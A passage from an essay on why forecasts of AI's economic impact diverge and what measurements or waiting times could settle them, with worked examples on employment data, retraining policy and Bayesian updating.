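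There are at least three other explanations. The economist Krugman says in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?* that economists know too little about the technology and that technologists aren't great at economics. That is probably true of many people, but it can't be the whole explanation. Two researchers on the same team at Epoch AI examined each other's reasoning at length, and their expected dates for milestones such as sustained growth above 5% still differed by a factor of two or three.

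*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, suggests another explanation, which is that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. If this explanation is right, forecasts of next year's unemployment should converge while forecasts for 2045 stay apart. But forecasters without this bias would also disagree more about 2045, because they have less evidence about it, so that pattern alone wouldn't confirm the explanation.

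*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the divide more specifically to economists treating bottlenecks as serious constraints on growth. This explanation is the most hopeful one because people can study bottlenecks. If a law firm's AI drafts contracts in seconds, the firm can record whether it serves more clients or whether the drafts wait for a partner's review. Records from many firms would be much stronger evidence than a model that allows both outcomes. The essay may well be right that the arguments made so far are weak, but arguments based on such records need not be.

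### Obstacles that better measurement can reduce

Employment figures often have several causes that cancel out. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Acemoglu says there is little evidence of wide AI adoption outside coding, and points out that employment in customer service has barely changed. But suppose a company has 1,000 customer service agents, and AI starts to handle a fifth of all enquiries. If faster answers lead customers to send 25% more enquiries, the company still needs 1,000 agents, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and its employment figures don't show that it has adopted AI.

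If no company is using AI, large job losses could follow once adoption begins. But if AI already handles a fifth of enquiries and nobody has lost a job, that is some evidence for the excited camp, which expects cheaper services to create more work. Counting how many enquiries AI settles without a person would show which is true. Many companies already keep such records, so the main problem is getting them to publish the numbers.

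Policy also makes the disagreement harder to settle, because governments may act on a forecast and prevent it from coming true. Suppose warnings about AI persuade Congress to pay firms to retrain office workers instead of dismissing them, and the employment rate at ages 25–54 is still 80% in 2030. People who predicted mass job loss will say the programme prevented it, and their opponents will say few jobs were ever at risk.

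Introducing the programme in some states a year or two before others would help measure its effect. If employment among office workers held up equally well in both groups, the programme probably made little difference. If employment fell only where the programme started late, the warning was at least partly right. Even a modest effect could decide a forecasting question. Economists who considered a retraining programme expected it to raise labour force participation by about one percentage point if AI progress is rapid. A similar effect on the employment rate could lift it from 77.5% to 78.5%, above the 78% threshold.

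Some responses to forecasts happen everywhere, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. If students across the country avoid computer science because of what they read about AI, researchers cannot use any state to see what would have happened without the warnings. They could ask students why they chose their subject, but the answers would be weaker evidence than a comparison between states.

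### Obstacles that only time removes

More precise data would not help much if both views predict nearly the same results for the next few years. Acemoglu thinks AI will be useful for "easy" tasks, where success is simple to define, but will contribute little to "hard" ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class. Korinek sees difficulty as a continuous scale that AI will climb. AI Frontiers proposes a test based on pay, in which Acemoglu is right if copywriters' pay falls while nurses and teachers remain valuable.

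However, Korinek's view also predicts that copywriters' pay should fall first, because an AI that moves from easy tasks to hard ones will reach copywriting well before nursing. The test can distinguish the two views only once AI has had time to reach the harder work, or has clearly failed to.

The size of the effect is just as ambiguous early on. In the invented figures below, AI displaces 0.1% of US workers in 2026. The yearly number doubles each year in the top row and rises by a fixed amount each year in the bottom row.

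| Workers displaced during the year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Rises by 0.1 points a year | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The rows differ by about 160,000 people in 2028. If 1.5% of workers lose their jobs in an ordinary month, that is about two days of normal job loss, too little for any survey to detect reliably. By 2030 the difference is about 1.8 million people. Real figures can be equally hard to interpret. Cunningham's notes include a Penn Wharton Budget Model estimate that employment in completely automatable jobs fell by 0.75% between 2021 and 2025. Someone who expects fast AI progress could read that as the start of a steep curve, and someone who doesn't could read it as proof that the curve is flat.

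Even large effects can take years to appear. Suppose a law firm decides in early 2027 that AI has made half its junior posts unnecessary. It has already promised jobs to the students who graduate that spring, so it cuts its summer programme for the students who graduate in 2028. The number of new associates first falls in autumn 2028, almost two years after the decision. Counting job offers instead of employees would reveal the cut in 2027. But it would take until the 2030s to learn whether the students who got no offer had found equally good careers elsewhere. (Productivity has its own delay, the J-curve.)

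Delays like these give each side a reasonable excuse for a failed prediction. In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that the sceptics were "winning on points", but added that people who predict explosive growth are not making a claim about 2026. That is fair, but the excuse should get weaker every year. Suppose Chloe gives the fast-AI view an 80% chance of being right, and thinks that if it is right, large job losses are equally likely to begin in any of the next ten years. Suppose also that no such losses can occur if the view is wrong. After $n$ years without them, her probability should be

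$$\frac{0.8\,(1-n/10)}{0.8\,(1-n/10)+0.2}.$$

The table compares this with what she should believe if she had said five years instead of ten.

| Years without large job losses | Chloe said ten years | Chloe said five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 74% | 62% |
| 5 | 67% | 0% |
| 8 | 44% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

If she said ten years, three uneventful ones should lower her confidence only slightly, so it is wrong to call her stubborn for staying at 74%. But if she extends the window by a year each time a year passes, nothing will ever lower her 80%. Similarly, an economist on the other side, who expects displaced workers to find new jobs, may call a fall in employment temporary, and should say beforehand whether that means two years or fifteen. Writing down the time limit prevents people from moving it, but everyone still has to wait until it runs out.

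### Signs of movement

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement organised by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that staff of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. The signatories warn that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They name large-scale job displacement as one risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity, and call for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

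The signatories agreed that these outcomes are possible, but not on how likely they are. Someone who gives radical change a 10% chance and someone who gives it a 90% chance can both honestly sign a sentence containing "may". They can also support the same policies. One sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same response. The statement is therefore good evidence that many prominent economists take rapid AI progress seriously, but it is weak evidence that they have changed their forecasts. Nobody published the signatories' probabilities from before or after they signed.

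A statement signed by 16 Nobel laureates could influence other people's forecasts. In Rosenberg and colleagues' adversarial collaboration, one of the questions expected to change each group's forecasts most was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. The researchers think the most likely reason is that people would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence. An economist who has ignored engineers' warnings may pay more attention when the laureates repeat them. But if the laureates signed only as a precaution, the economist would be treating their signatures as stronger evidence than they are.

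Opponents sometimes agree more than their public arguments suggest. Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson disagree sharply about how much AI will raise productivity, but Acemoglu told Fortune that they agree on many things.

Leam (December 2026) still described the debate as polarised in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*. The article criticises economic studies of AI for concentrating on how much more people could produce and seldom asking what the extra output would be for. The omission matters for employment too, because whether a displaced accountant finds work depends partly on what customers buy with the money that AI saves them. Employers will need more people if customers spend it on home care and restaurant meals, but may not if customers spend it on more AI services. Economists who agree about productivity could therefore still disagree about employment, and they would have little research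 to settle the question.
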